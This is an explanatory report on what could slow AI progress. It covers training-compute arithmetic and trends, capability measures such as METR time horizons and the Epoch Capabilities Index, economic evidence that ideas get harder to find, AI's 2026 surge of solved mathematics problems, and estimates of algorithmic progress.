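# What Could Slow AI Progress: Harder Research, Hardware Limits and the Concentration of Computing Power

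## What drives AI progress and what a slowdown would mean

Current artificial intelligence (AI) models are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer tunes these numbers until the model predicts a set of examples well. Since about 2010, such models have gone from labelling photographs to writing software and proving theorems, and developers have put more resources into building them every year. Whether developers can keep increasing those resources at the same pace is disputed.

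Researchers usually divide the inputs to AI progress into compute, algorithms, data and research effort. Compute is computing power, expressed either as a rate (operations per second) or as a total (operations used by a whole job). Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Developers use compute to train models, to run research trials (experimental compute) and to run finished models to produce answers (inference). Algorithms are the designs and training methods. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimates this fall at about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. Data are the text, images and worked problems a model learns from. Research effort is the labour of people, and increasingly of AI systems, looking for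 better methods. Research productivity is the progress per unit of that effort.

The inputs to AI progress depend on one another. Bigger models need more data, and researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats compute as the input that sets the pace of progress, because the most important algorithms were those that let developers use more of it. Epoch AI calls this assumption a key uncertainty. If it is wrong, progress could be faster than the trend in compute suggests.

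### From money to training compute

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, buys or rents specialised chips and runs them together for weeks or months on one job. The total FLOP used to train one model is its training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a simple way to work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

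A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100), would perform 10^20 FLOP per second at full speed. It never reaches that speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs. At 40%, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a 100-day run, which lasts 8.64 million seconds, uses about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in 2026 as the largest known run, used about 5 × 10^26. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, used about 2,500 chip-days on a chip about eight times slower than the H100. At 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 40,000 times less than the hypothetical 100-day run.

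An outsider who does not know the hardware can estimate training compute by counting operations instead. For each piece of data, the forward pass through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × pieces of data, where for a language model the pieces are words or fragments of words.

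Both methods can be far off when a company publishes little. Epoch AI says its confident estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones, including its estimate for GPT-4, by a factor of about thirty. The trend is more certain than any single estimate, because the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, much more than these margins of error.

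Money affects two parts of the formula, the number of chips and the time a developer can afford to run them. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that AI chips and staff were the largest expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up only 2–6% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates directly. The match is partly luck, because the rates cover somewhat different years, but it implies that about three quarters of the growth has come from higher spending and a quarter from better chip performance per dollar, measured on a logarithmic scale, where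 contributions add up.

### How fast training compute has grown

The fivefold figure applies to frontier language models since 2020 and has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It means a doubling about every five months. Epoch AI estimates that growth across notable models of every kind has been four to five times a year since 2010.

The formula also shows where the growth in training compute came from. Epoch AI found that, from 2018 on, the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2 measured for total training compute, because many models lack a figure for one component or another. The share of peak speed achieved also seems to have risen about 1.1-fold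 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown.

Of the trends that increase training compute, longer training runs are the least able to continue. A developer who trains for a very long time is committed to the algorithms and chips available at the start, so a rival who begins later with better ones can finish first with a better model. Epoch AI estimated that runs beyond about nine months stop being worthwhile, and that on trend the largest would reach that length around 2027. Run length may already have levelled off well below that. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing compensated, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year from more and faster chips alone. Developers can make up the difference by adding chips more quickly or by spreading one run over several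 data centres.

### Measuring what comes out

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. The error falls smoothly as these grow, but each equal reduction takes a larger increase in compute than the one before.

Error in this sense is mostly error at predicting the next piece of text, which is not what people buy models for. Other measures are meant to be closer to useful work. One is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that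 chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

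In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days across models since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. By then few of the test tasks were hard enough for the best models to fail. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, the newsletter Understanding AI noted. In November METR published results with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also says that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. It adds that these models still fall short of people where the work calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

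The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is relative to the others from the results of models that took several of them. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are informative only when compared, either between models or to see whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (trained to work through intermediate steps before answering), the top score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without such training. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and this can distort the ECI too.

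### What people mean by a slowdown

Someone who says that AI is "hitting a wall" may mean that an input is growing more slowly, that capability is growing more slowly, or that progress has stopped. These claims need different evidence, and people often go from one to the next without justifying the step.

Evidence that growth in an input is slowing comes from chip sales, data-centre construction, company accounts and estimates of individual training runs. It has to cover a few years, because the largest runs are rare and arrive in bursts. By this standard, slowdowns have already happened. In Epoch AI's analysis, growth in frontier training compute slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018, before GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models. More recently, growth in new AI computing capacity has dropped from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Training compute would still increase substantially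 at a lower growth rate. If it grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the largest run would be about 100 times bigger after five years, rather than about 3,000 times.

Evidence that capability itself is slowing would be a flatter slope on the ECI or a longer doubling time for the time horizon, in models from more than one developer. The tests must also leave room for higher scores, because once models solve nearly every task, their scores level off even if their abilities are still improving.

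GPT-4.5 shows the risk of reading too much into one release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, and that GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model released the following February, disappointed many people. Epoch AI later compared it with GPT-4o and found benchmark gains about as large as the extra compute would predict. It disappointed partly because smaller models with better training after the initial phase had caught up with it on coding. Although one use of compute had lost favour, the top ECI score was climbing quickly because developers had found another in reasoning training.

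Capability growth does not depend only on how fast training compute grows. The clearest recent evidence is METR's 11-week review of internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the estimate's weaknesses. METR's own range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, though even the low end is an acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look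 larger. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before publication. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

Showing that progress has stopped would take much more evidence, such as several generations of models, from several developers, that score no higher than their predecessors on tests with plenty of room for improvement. An early sign might be a broken scaling law, where a developer trains a model with far more compute and its error doesn't fall as the formula predicts. *AI in 2030* found little public evidence of such a break. Nothing in the 2026 record suggests that progress has stopped, and the time horizon is doubling in under four months.

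### Why progress might slow

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau (for instance, because of a shortage of data or energy), continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The arguments for a slowdown fall into three groups, which concern different parts of the process.

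One group of arguments for a slowdown holds that research gets harder as it goes on. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that science has already picked its "low-hanging fruit" and that algorithms improve most early on. Its example is sorting, where the big gain came between 1956 and 1959 and later methods were only slightly better. If AI research is like that, algorithmic progress will fade unless research effort keeps growing. In the comments, a reader argued that better methods must exist because people learn from far less data than AI models do, and the writer conceded that the part about algorithms was the essay's weakest.

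Another set of arguments for a slowdown rests on physical limits. The same essay argues that Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is close to its end, and cites forecasts that put the end around 2025. In the formula for training compute, such a limit would affect the peak speed of each chip and, where chips cannot exchange data fast enough, the share of that speed a large cluster achieves. It has not yet shown up in performance per dollar, which has risen 49% a year since 2023.

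The remaining family concerns budgets. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting hardware costs spread over the hardware's useful life. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them. A ceiling on spending would limit the number of chips and how long they run, which have driven most of the growth in training compute. If chip performance per dollar stopped improving but budgets kept rising at the current rate, training compute could still grow about 3.5-fold a year. If budgets were frozen while chips kept improving, it would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

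## Why research tends to get harder over time

Economists argued about whether research gets harder long before anyone applied the argument to AI, because in most theories of economic growth new ideas are what keeps living standards rising. Their usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For a technology at level A, it reads

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

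A might be the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a maize field, and its growth rate is the percentage improvement per year. S is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the field advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage improvement every year. If β is positive, ideas are getting harder to find, and the same researchers produce a smaller percentage improvement each year. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

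Suppose the technology grows at a steady rate. Then the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of the technology. Setting these equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, A^(−β) halves each time A doubles, so S^λ has to double to compensate. That requires effort, S, to quadruple. If effort grows 4% a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, and A doubles in that time. A therefore grows 2% a year, half as fast as effort.

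If effort stops growing, A still rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth declines. In the example, growth falls from 2% a year to 1% after 50 years and 0.67% after 100. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't imply a slowdown as long as effort grows fast enough, and the slowdown is gradual even if effort stops growing.

### What economists have measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to test this idea on real industries. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Companies report research spending more often than headcounts, so the paper divides that spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers.

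The most quoted example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Transistor counts kept doubling on schedule from the early 1970s to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working to increase them rose 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate per researcher, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

For maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, yields grew fairly steadily while seed research expanded greatly, so research productivity fell by roughly 5% a year. For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted drugs whose active ingredient was new to the US regulator. Research effort rose about ninefold from 1970. Productivity fell to about an eleventh of its initial level by 2007 but recovered to about a fifth by 2014, so it doesn't always decline. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since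 the 1930s, and productivity has fallen by an even larger factor, 41, because economic growth also slowed.

The annual decline in research productivity is a poor guide to which field is hardest, because it depends heavily on how fast the field is advancing. Chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 (with λ set to 1), so each doubling of productivity takes eight or nine times the effort of the last. Measured by the increase in effort per doubling, chips were one of the easiest technologies to keep improving, even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

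### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when research productivity is measured by percentage growth, but questions whether that is the right benchmark. Measuring absolute gains gives a very different result. Transistor counts rose roughly three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a researcher at the end of the period added over 100,000 times as many transistors a year as one at the beginning. It is odd to call this a collapse in productivity. Still, percentages are the right unit for the question Bloom and colleagues asked, which was how much effort it takes to keep an exponential trend going. People who extrapolate AI trends need to answer the same question.

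Deciding which researchers to count is a harder problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting the equation, discusses whether progress in computer chess depends on the few people who write the leading programs or on everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts near zero and grows much faster than the broad one, which makes research productivity appear to fall faster. Dividing spending by wages doesn't solve this problem, because the people a growing field attracts may be less able than those already in it.

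Bloom and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't work out how to add up research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They reported only the cases in which they were most confident, which makes the individual cases more reliable but means they aren't a random sample of technologies. In many of the datasets Erdil and colleagues examined, no measure of research effort made the equation fit significantly better than leaving effort out. The equation is a useful way to reason about research, but estimates of λ/β shouldn't be treated as physical constants.

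Output can be just as uncertain. Economists estimate economy-wide productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from economic growth, and the result depends on the method. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates for China after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one of about zero.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the whole-economy result. It matched firms' research spending with their patents and their growth. Patents per unit of research rose over four decades. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for declined. If that is right, firms are still finding new ideas and something else is slowing growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting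 Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a change in the law can alter how many patents firms file without changing what they invent. But the finding weakens the argument that slow economic growth reflects a shortage of ideas. It has much less bearing on Moore's law or crop yields, where people can count or weigh the physical output.

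*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, an essay on the Progress Forum, accepts that sustaining exponential growth takes exponentially more input. But it argues that people have become better at finding ideas, with more researchers and more efficient methods, and that over the long run this has generally outweighed the rising difficulty, since growth has accelerated through most of history. On this account, the slower growth of the past 50 years is the exception, and rising difficulty only partly explains it.

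### Why ideas would get harder to find

The simplest explanation is that researchers solve the easy problems first, which they will do if they can tell even roughly which ones are easy. But a new method or instrument can make more problems easy. For example, Erdil and colleagues tracked how much computing the open-source chess program Stockfish needed to play at a given strength. The amount fell gradually for years, then dropped sharply in 2020, when the program's developers added neural networks.

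Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed another explanation in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before adding to it. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams to cover a whole problem. Jones found signs of all this in US patent records. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and teams grew by about 17%, while inventors became less likely to move between fields. In later work on Nobel laureates and notable inventors, Jones found that the average age at which they did their great work had risen by about six years over the twentieth century, largely because they had started later.

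Either mechanism would produce a positive β, and data on growth and the number of researchers can't distinguish between them. If research is getting harder because the easy discoveries have already been made, AI systems face the same harder problems as people. But AI avoids much of the difficulty if the cause is the decades of training each person needs, because developers can copy a trained model that already knows several fields.

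Larger teams may also lower λ, since people spend time coordinating and sometimes duplicate work. This crowding could matter more than the depletion of ideas. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses. One found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time.

### The dispute over disruptive science

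Other researchers have looked in citations for signs that research is getting harder. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less "disruptive", meaning less likely to displace the work they built on. They used the CD index, which is the average score of the later works that cite a paper, its sources, or both. A later work scores +1 if it cites the paper but none of its sources, as though the paper had replaced them. It scores −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2 + 0)/10 = 0.4.

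Park, Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations in the first five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. For patents, it fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The averages fell because the number of less disruptive works grew so much, while the number of highly disruptive ones per year stayed about the same.

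The index is unreliable for papers whose references are missing from the database. No later work can share a source with such a paper, so every citation to it scores +1 and the paper gets the highest possible score. Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), attributed the reported decline to these entries, which make up a larger share of the older records. When they checked the documents themselves, they found that most did have references. The original charts of the index's distribution omitted these entries, although the calculations included them. The decline appeared even when citations were randomly shuffled, as long as the entries without references stayed in.

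Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains after removing those entries. Some decline may well be real, but it is weak evidence that research is getting harder. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, so a later work is more likely to cite both a paper and one of its sources. Such citations lower the index even if the discoveries are as important as ever.

### A surge of effort in mathematics

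In 2026 AI made research effort in pure mathematics much easier to obtain, which offers an unusual test of the idea that research gets harder. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The best earlier year had four, so the annual rate was about 16 times as high. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved with internal Claude models in November. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so the AI systems were not mainly refuting conjectures with single counterexamples.

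The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's ordinary top-tier service, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. That estimate excludes failed attempts. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost closer to $1,000 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for problems that specialists had worked on for years.

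Many problems can be solved at once even though problems get harder as a field advances, because the pace in the equation also depends on effort, which changed in 2026. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, if effort jumps tenfold and then stays flat, growth immediately rises from 2% a year to 6.3%, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. Growth then slows as difficulty increases, returning to 2% after about 34 years. By then the technology has reached 3.2 times its starting level, whereas steady 2% growth would have about doubled it. Anyone who looked only at the first few years would have seen a surge of results, even though β never changed. If effort keeps rising, for instance because AI systems improve, the surge lasts longer.

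The 2026 results offer plenty of evidence that problems vary enormously in difficulty. Leech and colleagues contrast the three-hour average with OpenAI's earlier use of 10,000 agents at once. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the firm's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who has no connection to the economics paper, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

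These figures come from different models and budgets, so they can't give a value for β. They do suggest that as AI systems solve the problems they can on any fixed list, the remaining ones will be harder on average, and the number solved will grow more slowly unless the systems improve or people add new problems. A proper estimate would need data on failures as well as successes, and OpenAI hasn't said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve.

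The wave of results does count against a cruder version of the argument, in which decades of slow human progress show that a field has little left to discover. Many of these problems had looked close to hopeless, perhaps partly because of the burden of knowledge. OpenAI's results cover most broad areas of mathematics, far more than any one person could master. The stated contribution of one of the most important proofs, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is to make two existing methods compatible. If other results are similar, people may have missed them because few individuals knew both of the methods needed.

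The number of solved problems is also only one measure of mathematical progress. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians have traditionally come up with new ones while struggling with the old. Solving the old ones in bulk could use up questions faster than people replace them. Hindustan Times reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, wrote a related open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have signed. They fear that AI companies will close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he has no doubt that some uses would follow once people understood the ideas in them.

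### Why laboratory science may differ

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it requires only thinking, and a computer can check the answer. About 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release came with proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies each logical step. A system that can check its own work this way can make thousands of attempts and discard the bad ones without waiting for a person to review them.

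Most sciences have no such check. Defector's example is physics, where several theories may be mathematically sound and only an experiment can decide between them. Better reasoning would help physicists choose which experiment to run, but they would still have to build the apparatus and wait for the data. The same is true of most industries Bloom and colleagues studied. A plant breeder has to grow the crop, and a drug company has to treat patients and see what happens.

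If thinking takes up half the time of a research project and experiments take up the other half, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only double the project's speed. If experiments take up 90% of the time, even instantaneous thinking would shorten the project by only 10%. Researchers can partly overcome this limit by running more experiments in parallel, simulating them, or designing each one to reveal more, but parallel experiments cost money and simulations are only as accurate as the theory behind them.

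AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. Its experiments run on computers and often produce a score within hours or days, so an AI system can do much of the work without doing physical experiments. But the experiments require computing power, and a method that does well in a small trial may not work in a large one.

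## Whether better AI algorithms are getting harder to find

Researchers measure progress in AI algorithms by how much computing it saves. They find two models from different dates that get the same score and divide the older model's training compute by the newer one's. In image recognition, for example, AlexNet was the best model of 2012. By 2019, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute. If the improvement was steady over those seven years, the compute needed fell about 1.7-fold a year, halving about every 15 months.

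Language models are harder to compare, because few tests have stayed in use for long. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text. In its version of the law, each parameter and each word of training data can count for more every year, and the fit estimates how much more. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three.

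Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the saving comes to about 22,000-fold, though no comparison in the data shows a gain that large. Parker Whitfill raised the more basic problem that the fit assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit can attribute gains from algorithms to compute, or the reverse. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, concedes that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

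### Why recent estimates are higher

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds much faster progress among models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year. An average weighted by the analyst's judgement was about 60-fold, which would halve the compute needed every two months.

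Trend lines fitted to so few models can be badly wrong. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

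Much of the gap between these figures arises because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates include at least some post-training, the stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning training improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute would have. Spread over two years, that gain alone would contribute a factor of about 3.2 a year, but it may not be repeated.

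MIRI's figure also describes how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists. They can do this partly by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distill, so a catch-up rate is a better guide to how soon rivals will match the leader than to how fast the leader will improve.

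Researchers also differ on how much of the progress comes from better data. Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training text, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explains most of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on every combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. Larger models may also gain less from carefully selected data, because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

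Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), is less convinced that the quality of the text improved so much. GPT-2 was probably trained on ten or more passes over a small dataset, so OpenAI could have saved a lot of compute by training it on a single pass over more text of the same quality. Gundlach puts the gain from quality alone at about two- to fourfold.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress may count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example of how such an estimate could be too high. A company enlarges its cluster, and the share of peak speed it achieves drops from 60% to 40%. When its engineers restore that share to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although each chip is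 doing no more useful work than before the expansion. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, far too little to account for the historical estimate.

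The researchers found much larger gains when they compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all parts of a passage in parallel and learns which parts are relevant to one another. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Excluding the error that no amount of training removes, the transformer's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, and the LSTM's fell in proportion to C^(−0.067).

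To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as C^0.39, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in C. An improvement whose benefit grows with compute is called scale-dependent.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule, named after lead author Jared Kaplan, that put most additional compute into larger models and little into more data. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which analyses the first version of the paper, the two rules perform about equally at 10^20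 FLOP, but the newer one cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten or more at frontier scale.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, rebalancing model size and data a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might give only a 20-fold gain.

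These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the largest used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the paper extends the results. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, produces totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The share from the transformer and the rebalancing stays above half across that range. It might even be too low. The paper credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word, with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with compute.

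If most gains are scale-dependent, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. If developers found no new algorithms but trained transformers with five times as much compute each year, their algorithms would still seem to improve about 1.9-fold a year when measured against an LSTM. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the apparent improvement would be about 1.4-fold, and with constant compute it would disappear. A forecast that slows compute but keeps algorithms improving at the historical rate is therefore too optimistic. Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain when compute rises as it did historically with a 155-fold gain when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, the switch to the transformer.

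Slower compute growth could also delay discovery. An idea whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small trial, as the Chinchilla rule would have, and researchers may drop it before testing it in a model large enough to show the benefit. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many changes that looked good in small models but failed in large ones.

The recent record doesn't fit this account perfectly. Ho points out in the Epoch AI review that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The acceleration at Anthropic is similar evidence, since METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. Forethought adds that larger models may allow the use of algorithms that nobody can exploit yet, in which case past progress at constant compute would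 be a poor guide to the future. So the case for a slowdown is good for pretraining but much weaker for post-training, where nobody has measured how gains change with scale.

### How much compute a new idea needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute it took to develop new algorithms. Barnett went through the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and listed 36 pretraining innovations that their developers had used. For each innovation, Barnett read the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used in every experiment and noted the speed of the hardware.

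Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, roughly a ten-millionth of the computation in the 100-day training run described in the first section. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and required only brief tests, though some of those tests used a lot of hardware.

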